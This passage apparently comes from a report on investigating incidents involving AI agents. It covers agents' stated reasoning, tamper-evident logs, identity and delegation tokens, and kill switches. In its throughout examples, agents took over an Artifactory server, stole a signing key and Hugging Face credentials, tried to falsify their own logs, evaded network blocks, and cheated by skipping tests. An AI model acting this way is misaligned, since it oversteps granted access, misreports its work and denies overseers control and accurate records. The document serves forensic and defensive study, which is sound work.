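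The framework is a useful checklist, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Its one case study, of the EchoLeak vulnerability, used public information, so it could not show whether investigators with full records would agree on a cause. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur and that their list of causes is incomplete. The framework's focus on the agent also leaves out much of what went wrong at OpenAI. The advice on 27 June to let the run continue, and the failure to pass on what a team had seen in May, do not clearly fit any of the three groups. An investigator would need to add the operator's own decisions to the chain of causes.

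### Why stated reasoning is not proof

Reasoning text can show what an agent planned to do. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. Because this text comes before the action, an investigator can check whether the agent did what it wrote. The text can also reveal a false assumption that the action alone would not.

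But a model may also write a plausible justification that omits the input that changed its decision. Ezell and colleagues point to OpenAI's finding that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Suspicious reasoning in a log is therefore stronger evidence of misbehaviour than its absence is of good behaviour.

Reasoning text also needs interpretation. OpenAI, in its technical report, and the outside investigators gave different accounts of what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, although both had transcripts.

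A stronger test is to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. Suppose the agent wrote that it deleted the orders table because it was following the ticket to remove old tables, but the investigator suspects the note in its memory. The investigator could restore the same model version, inputs and a copy of the database, then run the agent 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent deleted the table in 17 runs with the note and 2 without, the note very probably mattered, despite the agent's explanation. The test shows what influences this agent under these conditions, but it cannot prove what happened in the original incident, and it works only if the operator kept everything needed to recreate those conditions accurately.

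### The receiving system's log as a check

The harness can record what the agent requested and what the tool returned, but only the system the tool acts on can record what that system did in response. If the transcript shows that the script deleted one table and the database log shows three deletions, the investigator has found either an error in the script's report or deletions by someone else. Different programs wrote the two logs, so a single fault or false report is less likely to have affected both.

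Disagreement between the harness's record and the database log can be as useful as agreement. If a request appears only in the harness's record, it may have failed on the way, or the tool may have falsely reported success. A deletion that appears only in the database log may have come from an agent that bypassed its harness, for example by using a copied password.

The check works only if the agent could not change the receiving log. When agents gained administrator rights on OpenAI's Artifactory server in June 2026, that server's own log was no longer independent evidence of their later actions, because an administrator can often edit or delete local files. A copy that the server immediately sends to another machine, under different credentials, is much better evidence. But whoever controls the server still controls what it sends, so the copy is more reliable for entries made before the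 takeover than for those made after it.

### How tamper evidence works

Tamper-evident logging lets an investigator detect changes made to a record after it was written, but does not prevent them. Most methods rely on a hash function, written H, which turns any amount of data into a short value. The same data always produces the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that produce the same value under a modern function such as SHA-256.

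In a hash chain, each new value depends on the new entry and on the value before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the entry with number i, `h_i` is its hash value, and the two bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, `h_0`. For the first entry, the software joins `h_0` to `e_1` and hashes the result to get `h_1`. It then does the same with `h_1` and `e_2` to get `h_2`, and so on. To check the log, an investigator repeats the calculation from the beginning and compares the final value with the stored one.

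If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, `h_500` and every later hash value change. An attacker who controls the log can quickly recompute all 501 values and leave a consistent chain. A checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash value held by someone else, protects against this. If someone else holds `h_900`, any change to the first 900 entries will show. The attacker can still rewrite the last 100 without detection until the next checkpoint.

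Forward-secure keys reduce this exposure. The software adds a code to each entry, calculated from the entry and a secret key. It then derives the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the current one:

`K_(i+1) = H(K_i)`

An attacker who breaks in after entry 700 finds only `K_701`. They can use it to calculate later keys and forge later entries, but cannot run the hash backwards to get the keys for the first 700. Someone outside the system keeps the first key and can use it to check every entry. That person could also forge entries, so they must be trustworthy. The method fails if an old key survives in a backup or in the machine's memory.

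A log signed with one permanent key lacks this protection, because anyone who steals the key can alter old entries and sign them again. OpenAI's responders faced a related problem in July, when Artifactory's stolen permanent signing key let agents make new login tokens after the company had revoked the old ones.

Merkle trees let someone check one entry without processing the whole log. The software hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value, called the root, remains. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels of pairing, because 1,048,576 is 2^20.

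The log's keeper can show that an entry belongs to the log by supplying the neighbouring hash at each level. The investigator combines the entry's hash with the first neighbour, combines the result with the second, and continues to the top. If the final value matches a root the investigator already trusts, the entry is in the log. This inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and doubling the log adds one more hash. With a plain hash chain, checking an early entry against the latest value would require processing every later entry.

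An inclusion proof also lets a company show an outsider one tool call while keeping the others private. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Neither proof helps if the company gives one root to a regulator and a different root to a customer, so people who rely on the log need a way to compare the roots they receive.

### What a valid log can still hide

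All these methods protect an entry only from the moment the logging software adds it. If the harness records the wrong agent, a tool returns a false success, or an agent alters the text before the logging software receives it, the software will hash the false entry like any other. Agents in the July 2026 tests tried to falsify their own message logs. The logging software should therefore run outside the agent's reach and take its data directly from the tool calls, and investigators should compare important entries with the receiving system's log.

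A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. It links entry 500 to entry 501 whether or not the agent did something in between. Numbering the entries does not help, because the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry. An operator can reduce the number of unlogged events by having the harness write one entry before each tool call and another after it. If the second entry is missing, the log still shows that the call started and that its result is unknown. Calls that bypass the harness will not appear in the log, and only other systems can reveal them.

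Entries deleted from the end of a log are harder to notice than a changed entry. If an attacker deletes the last 50 of 1,000 entries, the remaining 950 still form a valid chain, just as they did when entry 950 was the newest. A checkpoint of `h_1000` held elsewhere would expose the deletion, but a checkpoint of `h_900` would not. Forward-secure keys help a little, because the attacker no longer has `K_951` and cannot convincingly continue the log after entry 950. But the attacker can leave the log ending at entry 950, which will look as if the agent stopped or the machine failed.

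One remedy is to have the software write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that any gap in the log is suspicious. Sending frequent checkpoints to an outside system is a stronger remedy. If the log sends one every minute, an attacker who breaks in later can remove at most about a minute of activity from before the break-in without detection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went from one process to control of several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a daily checkpoint could have left the record of the whole takeover unprotected.

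### Cost, privacy and secrets

The objections to recording everything are serious, and every common answer to them takes something away from the investigator.

Storage can grow faster than operators expect because an agent's input usually includes the history of its run. If each step adds 8 kilobytes, the input at step 200 is 1.6 megabytes, and recording the complete input at every step takes about 160 megabytes. An operator can save nearly all of this by storing each piece of text once and recording references to it. To reconstruct an input, an investigator then needs those references and a record of which pieces the harness included and in what order. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage with references for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, but its page lists a common method for recording the references as future work.

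OpenTelemetry also allows software to shorten long messages, which saves even more storage. But this may cut off a malicious instruction at the end of a long web page.

Privacy is a harder problem because prompts and tool results can contain medical details, private messages or the contents of a customer database. Redacting this material before storage removes it from the log permanently. An investigator may then know that an agent sent out 40 customer records but be unable to notify the customers concerned. Redacting the text of emails could also remove the hidden instruction that caused the incident.

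Replacing each name with a consistent code still lets the investigator see that the same person appears in two calls, but it also makes it easier for others to identify that person. Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs for incident reports and complete logs for investigators who later ask for them. This avoids losing information but leaves the sensitive data in storage.

Deletion can also conflict with tamper evidence. If the hash chain covers a customer's message and the operator later erases it, an investigator can no longer recalculate the chain from the entries. The operator can avoid this by storing the message elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain, with a random value mixed in so that nobody can guess a short message by trying likely ones. The investigator can then still verify the chain after the deletion, but it shows only that a message existed. If someone else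 supplies a copy, the investigator can perhaps confirm the wording.

Tiered retention keeps complete logs for a short period and selected or reduced ones for longer. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending the period when an investigation begins, and setting a longer one from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases from a user's account. They cite Anthropic's 2025 practice as a model: it kept logs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies, unless the law required otherwise. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible.

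Keeping logs for a short period works well for incidents that people notice quickly, but it can erase the early evidence of those they notice late. OpenAI's agents wrote their first file to Artifactory on 8 May, and the company did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, 73 days later. Under a strict 30-day limit, OpenAI would by then have lost its logs from before 20 June, including those of the message board's beginnings and the use of leaked Hugging Face tokens on 26 May. It might have concluded that the trouble began much later than it did. Extending the limit after discovering the incident would have been too late to save those logs.

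Logs can also expose passwords and keys. OpenTelemetry warns that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and an agent that runs a command with a password in it will put the password in the log. Anyone who can read the log, including another agent, can then use the password. The agents in the July incident searched for credentials and found working ones in a public dataset and a server's cache.

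Software can mask secrets before it writes a log entry, but it usually recognises them by their format and will miss unusual ones. If it replaces every secret with the same row of asterisks, the investigator can't tell which credential the agent used or which one to revoke. Recording a hash of each long, random key instead lets the investigator identify the key. This is unsafe for ordinary passwords, because an attacker can hash guesses until one matches.

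Operators can also keep complete records and restrict who may read them. This preserves the most evidence, and OpenTelemetry notes that separate storage makes separate access rules possible. But restricting access causes delay when speed matters most. An engineer responding to an alert at night may see that an agent made 300 calls but lack permission to read what was in them. Emergency access that opens the records immediately and notifies a supervisor can shorten the delay, if operators set it up beforehand.

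Restricted access also limits who can check the conclusions. Ezell and colleagues warn that the few people allowed to see confidential records, such as regulators, may lack the technical expertise to analyse them. They propose making some of the incident data public, or having investigators report regularly on trends to an oversight body.

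## How is an action traced to the agent and person behind it?

A log can identify an agent only as precisely as the credential the agent used. In the example of the missing orders table, the harness's complete record of the deletion identified the running copy of the agent. The database provides the independent check, but it records whatever identity the caller presents.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes causal attribution, which identifies the agent that produced an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised the agent to act. An investigator may be able to establish one but not the other.

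### Four arrangements and what they leave in the log

Suppose an employee called Maria wrote the ticket to "remove old tables", and the third running copy of the record-moving agent deleted the orders table while working on that ticket. The database log entry depends on how the company gives its agents access. The table below assumes that nobody has stolen a credential.

| Arrangement | Name in the database log | What an investigator can tell | What remains unknown |
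|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | svc-ops | One of three agents deleted the table | Which agent, which copy, and for whom |
| Borrowed user token | maria | Someone or something with Maria's access deleted it | Whether it was Maria or an agent |
| Identity per agent type | record-mover | The record-moving agent deleted it | Which copy, and for whom |
| Identity per instance, with recorded delegation | record-mover-3, for maria | Copy 3 deleted it while acting for Maria | Whether Maria wanted this table deleted |

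A borrowed token can be more misleading than a shared account. A log entry for "svc-ops" leaves the investigator with three suspects, but an entry for "maria" points only to Maria, even though she may have been asleep at 02:14. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, warns that systems often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. Agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing cause the same problem, because they appear to the website as the user.

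An identity shared by all agents of one type is enough to identify the team responsible and the permissions it granted, but not to tell which of 50 copies running at the same time was the only one that had read a malicious document.

The last arrangement works only if the database records both names in its log. Many older systems accept only a simple key, so South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that checks the agent's detailed token and swaps it for the key. This gives the agent access, but the database log will then contain only the gateway's key, so the investigator will need the gateway's log to identify the agent and the employee.

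When an action within a single company can't be traced to a responsible person, the fault is usually in how the company deployed the agent. Reid and colleagues list three ways this happens: agents share credentials, an agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the identity system doesn't connect agents to accountable owners. They think mature standards can already prevent all three problems.

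### Impersonation and delegation

The main such standard is OAuth, a framework in which an authorisation server issues tokens that give software limited access to other systems. *RFC 8693* defines an extension called token exchange, which lets software trade one token for another. It also defines how impersonation differs from delegation.

When A impersonates B, A receives B's rights within a defined context, and the receiving system cannot distinguish A from B there. Those rights may be narrow, brief or limited to a single use, so an agent can still impersonate Maria even if its use of her token is restricted. The server that issued the token may detect the impersonation, but the standard does not require any part of the system to do so.

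With delegation, A keeps its own identity. B gives A some of its rights, and the receiving system can see that A is acting for B.

To get a delegated token, the agent and the authorisation server go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the server a subject token, which represents Maria, the person it is acting for.
2. The agent adds an actor token, which represents the agent itself.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's rules. Maria's token may contain a "may_act" entry naming who is allowed to act for her.
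4. The server issues a new token, ideally one that works only for the orders database and only for the actions the task requires.

The actor token is optional. If the agent leaves it out, delegation is impossible and the new token represents only Maria. Even if the agent includes it, the server's rules determine whether the new token names both parties. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have database logs that name only Maria.

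### Reading a delegated token

After the exchange, the agent might hold a token with these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "orders-database",
  "exp": 1781230746,
  "jti": "t-5521",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "record-mover-3" }
}
```

This is a JSON Web Token, a common format in which each line is called a claim. The authorisation server normally signs the token so that the database can detect changes. The claims "iss", "aud" and "exp" contain the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The subject, "sub", is Maria, and the actor, "act", is copy 3 of the record-moving agent.

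Suppose copy 3 starts a sub-agent to run the clean-up script, and the sub-agent exchanges this token for one of its own:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "orders-database",
  "exp": 1781230746,
  "jti": "t-5522",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-helper-1",
    "act": { "sub": "record-mover-3" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" claim names the current actor, which is now the sub-agent. When the database decides whether to allow the deletion, it must consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims, which include Maria as the subject. Copy 3 is a prior actor, so its entry is informational only. If the company wants to stop copy 3 from getting deletions done through helpers, it has to refuse the exchange at the authorisation server.

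The investigator, however, needs the informational entry, because it connects the deletion to the agent that started the work. It is also the entry most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing, because an error in a prior actor's name has no effect on access. An error in the current actor's name, by contrast, will probably cause refused requests and complaints.

The "jti" claim is the token's identifier. If the database logs it, an investigator can distinguish this token from another that Maria and the same agent used an hour earlier, but cannot distinguish two calls made with the same token. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The investigator can therefore follow t-5522 back to t-5521 and then to Maria's original login only if the authorisation server logged both tokens' identifiers together at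 each exchange.

Even a perfect chain shows only that the server issued the token on Maria's behalf. She may have authorised general maintenance without thinking about the orders table. For sensitive actions, South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends a request to the user's own device and records the answer. The request can describe the proposed action, so the record would show whether Maria had approved this deletion. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, objects that CIBA cannot keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. South partly agrees, because people who receive thousands of requests start approving them without reading. One of his remedies is to ask only about unusual or risky actions, but then investigators would have no record of individual approval for routine ones.

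### Proving which copy is running

The actor token is useful only if the authorisation server can reliably verify that the caller is copy 3. A password in the agent's configuration is poor proof, because every copy has the same configuration and anyone who reads the file can use the password.

Workload identity gives a running program an identity based on where and how it is running. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE component on the machine checks properties of the program, such as the account it runs under or the software package it started from. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived, signed identity document and replaces it automatically before it expires. The agent can use this document instead of a permanent shared password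 to prove its identity to other services.

By default, identical copies of an agent often match the same registered entry and receive the same name. An operator who wants the log to show "record-mover-3", and not just "record-mover", has to give each copy a distinct name.

*AI Identity* classifies SPIFFE as an identity layer without authorisation, so it can establish which program is calling but not what the program may do or for whom. South adds that an agent's identity should include its model, version and capabilities, because two programs in the same place can behave very differently if they use different models. If a hidden instruction takes over copy 3, the copy's identity stays valid, so the investigator has to look for the cause in the transcript.

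### Making a stolen copy fail

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. If an agent finds Maria's bearer token in a log file, it can use it until the token expires or someone revokes it. A short lifetime helps, and an example token in RFC 8693 lasts 60 seconds. But an agent can do a lot in a minute, and many passwords and access keys last for months.

Binding the token to its holder gives stronger protection. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the authorisation server the public one. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's "cnf" claim. Whenever the agent uses the token, it must also prove that it has the private key, and the database checks the proof against the fingerprint. A thief who copied only the token cannot provide this proof.

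South mentions two ways to do this. With mutual TLS, the agent proves it has the key when it opens an encrypted connection. With DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the agent signs a small message for each request. The OpenID Foundation already requires one or the other in FAPI, its security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers.

Binding fails if the thief can copy the private key along with the token, which is easy if both are in the same folder. A company can keep the key in a separate device or program that signs requests but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the agent's machine may still be able to request signatures, but only while the access lasts. Binding also fails if someone steals the authorisation server's signing key, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory's.

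The exchange service can undo some of this protection if it doesn't require callers to authenticate. Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token may then be able to trade it for others. The new tokens would identify the thief as the victim in systems that the original token could not reach.

### When the log names the wrong party

If an agent finds and uses Maria's valid credential, the system will check the credential correctly and record her name. The log entry is accurate, and tamper-evident logging will confirm that nobody has changed it. But an investigator could still wrongly conclude from it that Maria made the request, when it only shows that her credential was used.

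OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face users in May and July 2026. Even if every OpenAI agent had had its own identity, Hugging Face's logs would not have recorded it, because an agent using a stolen credential does not present its own.

The investigator has to check the identity in the log against the transcripts. Suppose the database log attributes a deletion to copy 2 of the finance agent. If that copy's transcript contains a call with the same time, target and arguments, the two records support each other. If it doesn't, either the transcript is incomplete or something else used that copy's credential. The investigator then searches the other agents' transcripts for the missing call.

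The investigator needs to find the call itself, ideally supported by a network address or another record that the agent could not change. Finding the credential in another agent's transcript is not enough, because several transcripts may contain the same one. Agents can pass credentials to each other, as they did on the message board in July. If a person's name is in the log, the investigator should also check that person's devices and login history before accusing anyone.

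A victim such as Hugging Face cannot make this comparison without the operator's transcripts, and it may not know which operator to ask.

Giving each copy its own identity can still help on the operator's side. If every outgoing request has to pass through a gateway that authenticates the copy making it, the gateway's log will record which copy contacted which outside service, whatever credential the copy used there. The account names in OpenAI's package server log could not identify the copy because the credential was shared.

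### Agents that start or instruct other agents

A sub-agent that uses its parent's credential will appear in other systems' logs as the parent. Reid and colleagues therefore want identifiers that distinguish individual instances, including sub-agents and otherwise identical peers. If sub-agents sharing the parent's credential keep running after the parent stops, the logs will attribute their new actions to the stopped parent. Those entries may be the investigator's first sign that the sub-agents exist.

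Nested "act" claims record a chain only if each agent exchanges the token it received. Suppose the finance agent, which has no permission to delete tables, sends a message asking the record-moving agent to do it. The record-moving agent treats the message as legitimate and uses its own permission. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The token names the record-moving agent and whoever it was already working for, but not the finance agent, so only the message shows where the request came from.

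Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged step and narrowing it each time one agent delegates to another. With token exchange, the authorisation server can narrow the authority and log every hand-over. South describes an alternative in which an agent uses the Macaroons or Biscuits token format to create a more restricted token without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works when the issuer is unavailable, but the issuer then has no record of the hand-over. The investigator has to rely on the agents' transcripts and on the token, if someone kept it.

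An agent in a team's chat channel may combine requests from five people with different permissions, but the "sub" claim can hold only one subject. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared by a group. The operator can choose one person for each task and record that choice, but it may be somewhat arbitrary if the instruction came out of a conversation.

An incident may also have no single agent behind it. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. In such cases, better identity records would give investigators a complete list of the agents involved, but not a single decisive actor.

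### Identities across organisations

The name "record-mover-3" means something only to the company that issued it. An outside supplier needs to know which company issued the name, whether it is genuine and who is accountable for the agent. Workload identity does not easily provide this information, because SPIFFE relies on knowing and controlling the machines a program runs on, and a supplier usually doesn't know or control its customer's machines.

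Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system for organisations that have agreed to common rules. The system would link each agent to a principal that any participant can verify. Each organisation would also sign the records of its own agents' actions, so it could not later present a different version without being noticed.

On the open internet there may be no such agreement. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody issues them to agents that people run themselves. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Technical standards for portable identities exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer. Their closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates to websites, and they suggest that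 a standards body with government funding might set up an equivalent for agents.

South describes four models that could coexist:

- a service account with added details about the agent's model, provider and version
- an identity derived from the user's, for agents that act on a person's behalf
- a federation in which organisations recognise each other's identities
- a portable identity for each agent instance, which controls its own keys

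South thinks companies will most likely choose the service account in the near term. It is also the easiest to add to existing systems, but on its own it does not record whom the agent was acting for.

Several proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the main internet standards, would fill gaps in token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors over several exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, including versions that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor.

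*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026, author's copy) proposes that different kinds of token represent actors in the same way. It separates the registered software, the person authorising the action and the actor exercising that authority, so that a receiving system does not have to guess one from another. It would also apply the "cnf" claim consistently. If suppliers adopted such rules, an investigator could read delegation records from two companies without first learning each company's conventions.

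These proposals are still far from common practice. The drafts by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness will expire in December and November 2026 unless renewed or advanced. *AI Identity* describes the AIMS draft, another individual submission, as more comprehensive because it covers dual identities and the agent's life cycle, but says it leaves key security questions open. Outside the IETF, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would extend a common login standard with agent identities, delegation chains and evidence of an agent's origin and integrity. NIST's concept paper does not settle which approach organisations should use.

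Pustozerova and colleagues note that the logging provisions of the EU's AI Act do not require a field for recording delegation. An operator could therefore keep all the logs the Act requires and still be unable to show which agent passed a task to which.

### Is an identity for every copy worth the cost?

The administrative objection to giving each agent instance its own identity is that agents can appear and disappear far faster than employees. Someone has to approve each identity, assign it an owner, set its permissions and remove it afterwards. A company with 40 types of agent, each running 250 times a day, would create 10,000 identities a day, too many for any administrator to review individually.

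The company can register the 40 types, each with an owner and a maximum set of permissions, and have software issue a short-lived identity to every copy, so the administrator does not have to. It then needs to keep a record connecting each identity to its run. At 200 bytes each, these records take up only 2 megabytes a day, or 730 megabytes a year. The larger task is changing the databases, gateways and suppliers' systems to accept and log the new identities.

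When a company retires an agent, South wants it to delete the agent's identity from every connected system so that nobody can use that identity again. Investigators still need an archived record of the identity, its owner and when it was valid. The company should also never reuse the name, or an old log entry may appear to refer to a new agent.

If only one copy of an agent runs at a time and it can only read public documents, the agent's type and the time of the action are probably enough to identify it. Separate identities are much more useful when many copies run at once, act for different people, and can delete data or spend money. A company with a limited budget should start with those agents.

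The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. If every token contains Maria's name, each system her agents contact receives a record of what she was working on and when. South acknowledges that the links an auditor needs also let someone build a detailed profile of a person across many services. An employee might reasonably object to such profiling even if every agent behaved perfectly.

Jones and colleagues recommend including only the data that a token's recipient needs, and they allow a pseudonym in place of the user's name. Maria's company could use a different pseudonym with each supplier and keep the key that links the pseudonyms to her. Suppliers could not easily combine their records, but a supplier investigating an incident would need the company's help to identify her. South also suggests cryptographic proofs that show an agent has permission, for example to read medical data, without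 revealing its identity. Unless someone keeps a way to reverse the anonymity, an investigator would learn that an authorised agent had acted but not which one.

Inside a company, a reasonable compromise is to record the agent copy and the person in separate places. Every system can log "record-mover-3" and the token's identifier, while only the authorisation server's restricted log connects that token to Maria. An engineer could then trace the deletion to one running copy without learning whose ticket it was working on, and an investigator with permission could look up the name. That restricted log would be essential evidence, so the company would need to copy it elsewhere and keep it for at least as long as the logs that depend on it.

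## What does a kill switch stop, and what does it do to the evidence?

Suppose the company in the example has traced the missing orders table to the third copy of its record-moving agent. Ending that copy's program would leave any sub-agents, queued jobs and issued tokens active, and would erase whatever the agent held in working memory.

### Six levels at which responders can stop an agent

| What responders stop | What may keep running | What evidence they may lose |
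|---|---|---|
| The process (the agent's running program) | Sub-agents, queued jobs and commands already sent to other systems | Working memory, the current context and temporary files |
| A single tool | The agent, which may reach the same data with another tool | Little at once, but the agent can still overwrite files |
| The credential | The agent, its other credentials, tokens already issued and open sessions | The link between an account and its owner, if someone deletes the account |
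| The network path | The agent on its own machine, and jobs already running elsewhere | Live connections, and any logs that travel by the same route |
| A class of workload | Agents running under another label, and jobs left on other systems | Memory and temporary disks from every run, including runs nobody has examined |
| The model | Scripts, scheduled jobs, new accounts and copies of the model elsewhere | The chance to re-run the incident, if someone deletes the model files |

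A forced stop gives a program no time to save its work. Responders lose little of the transcript if the harness sends each entry to another machine immediately, but they lose all of it if the harness writes it only at the end of a run. Many harnesses run in a container, a packaged environment with a temporary disk. Removing the container deletes that disk, including the agent's downloaded files and draft scripts. Programs that the agent started may keep running after it stops. Companies also often use software that restarts failed services, and this software may start a new copy of the agent within seconds.

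Disabling a single tool disrupts other work the least. For serious cases without confirmed harm, Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* suggests disabling the affected tool or switching the agent to read-only mode. But the agent is still running and can look for another way to do the same thing. After OpenAI blocked the routes to the internet that it knew about, its agents were back online within two days.

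Revoking a credential may not close the connections an agent opened with it, because many databases check a password only at login. A new firewall rule may also apply only to new connections. Responders therefore have to end open sessions separately. When they cut the network, they should leave a route open for the logs.

Stopping a class of workload or a whole model is useful when nobody knows which copy is responsible, but it interrupts a lot of unrelated work. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares it to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. He would isolate the one agent, then reboot or regenerate it. JetStream sells software that does this, but the advice is sensible for the common fault he describes, an agent stuck in a costly loop. However, a reboot clears the memory that might show investigators why the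 agent malfunctioned. Copying the memory after isolating the agent and before rebooting it would preserve that evidence.

Even a model-level stop is incomplete, because a script can keep running without a model. A different model can also use what the first one left behind, as happened in July with Artifactory's stolen signing key. An operator can stop only the copies it can find, and OpenAI's last known shutdown came ten days after its first stop order. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, another vendor, considers a universal switch "near impossible to implement today", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

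### Why a revoked token may still work

Copy 3 used a self-contained token. The database checks the token's signature, intended recipient and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. Revoking the token changes none of these, so the database keeps accepting it until it expires.

RFC 7009, the IETF's standard for revoking OAuth tokens, defines how software sends the authorisation server a request to cancel a token. It does not define how the server then notifies the databases and other systems that accept the token. For self-contained tokens, it leaves this notification to the operator or suggests using short-lived tokens instead.

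One remedy is token introspection, which the IETF defines in RFC 7662. The database sends the token to the authorisation server, which reports whether it is still active. This adds a query to each request and makes the database depend on the server, so operators may reuse each answer for a short time. Reusing answers brings back some of the delay between revoking a token and blocking its use.

Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a company's identity system can send a signed message to every subscribed system when the company ends a session or changes a credential. This requires far fewer messages than constant queries, but it has no effect on a system that did not subscribe or that ignores the message.

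Responders can estimate what the delay may cost:

`N = r × L`

Here N is how many more actions the agent can take, r is how many it takes per minute, and L is how many minutes of authority it has left. In the example, the token expires at 02:19:06. If the company revokes it at 02:15:06 and the agent is deleting 60 records a minute, L is 4 and N is 240. If the database used introspection and reused answers for at most 10 seconds, N would be no more than 10. If the token had been valid for an hour from 02:14:06, L would be 59 and N would be 3,540.

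L must be the longest time that the agent retains authority by any route. An open database session may outlast the token. A refresh token, which lets software get new tokens without another login, can keep renewing the authority until someone revokes the refresh token too. Sub-agents add their own actions, so five of them with the same speed and time left would raise the total from 240 to 1,440. The formula also counts actions rather than harm, so deleting the whole orders table counts as a single action.

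Short lifetimes are the simplest way to reduce L. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity". Replacing the authorisation server's signing key is more drastic, because it invalidates every token made with the old key, including those of legitimate users as well as forged ones. The change takes effect only as each system stops using its saved copy of the old public key.

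### An order of actions that keeps the evidence

Responders with the authority to order a stop can usually limit the harm and keep the evidence by working in this order:

1. **Block outward effects.** Cut off the agent's tools and network access, and pause the queues that hold its jobs. Leave a route for the logs.
2. **Freeze and copy its state.** Suspend the program or its virtual machine instead of ending it. Copy the memory, disk, temporary files and queued jobs, and record a hash of each copy.
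3. **Revoke credentials and signing keys.** Include refresh tokens and anything the agent found, created or passed on. Disable accounts and keep their records.
4. **End the processes.** Include sub-agents, scheduled jobs and any software that would restart them.
5. **Verify silence in the receiving systems.** Check that no new actions arrive under any identity the agent could have used.

Responders should freeze the agent before revoking its credentials, because a running agent may react to a refused request by looking for another credential. The copied memory can also reveal credentials that nobody knew the agent had. But if someone else may hold the same credential, responders should revoke it immediately, because freezing the agent won't stop that person from using it. The memory copy will contain working passwords and perhaps customer data, so it needs the same restrictions as a complete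 transcript.

Responders have to keep verifying for longer than L and longer than the gap between scheduled jobs. If the agent queued a job for the following night, an hour without activity is weak evidence that it has stopped. Responders can also send the database a harmless request with a revoked token. If the database accepts the token, the revocation has not reached that system.

Many companies may struggle to measure a rogue agent's impact quickly. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders believed they could root out rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes, according to IT Brew.

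Microsoft's workflow has a different order for the most severe incidents. Responders activate the kill switch immediately, then isolate the agent from the network, then preserve the audit logs. The workflow also lists session-state snapshots among the evidence to collect for every incident, but if that state exists only in memory, the kill switch destroys it before anyone can take the snapshot. Ending the agent before isolating it also briefly leaves its sub-agents able to reach other systems. Building the snapshot and the network block into the kill command would fix both problems and add very little time to the response.

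### When to give up evidence

A frozen program cannot act, so copying it rarely adds to the harm. Responders have to choose between stopping the harm and saving the evidence when they can neither freeze the agent nor block its effects quickly. Suppose an agent sends 20 mistaken payments a minute, averaging $500 each, and the company cannot recall them. The company loses $10,000 a minute, so taking ten minutes to copy the running machine's memory would cost it $100,000. The bank's records and the transcript will probably show most of what happened anyway, so the company should end the program at once.

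When an agent endangers lives, for example by giving wrong commands to medical equipment, responders should stop it without waiting to copy its memory. They may first have to switch the equipment to manual control, because a sudden stop could also be dangerous. Whenever responders give up evidence, they should record what they gave up and why, so that investigators do not later mistake its absence for a cover-up.

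### How Knight Capital made its failure worse

Acting fast is not enough if the diagnosis is wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the brokerage Knight Capital describes such a failure involving conventional trading software, not an AI agent.

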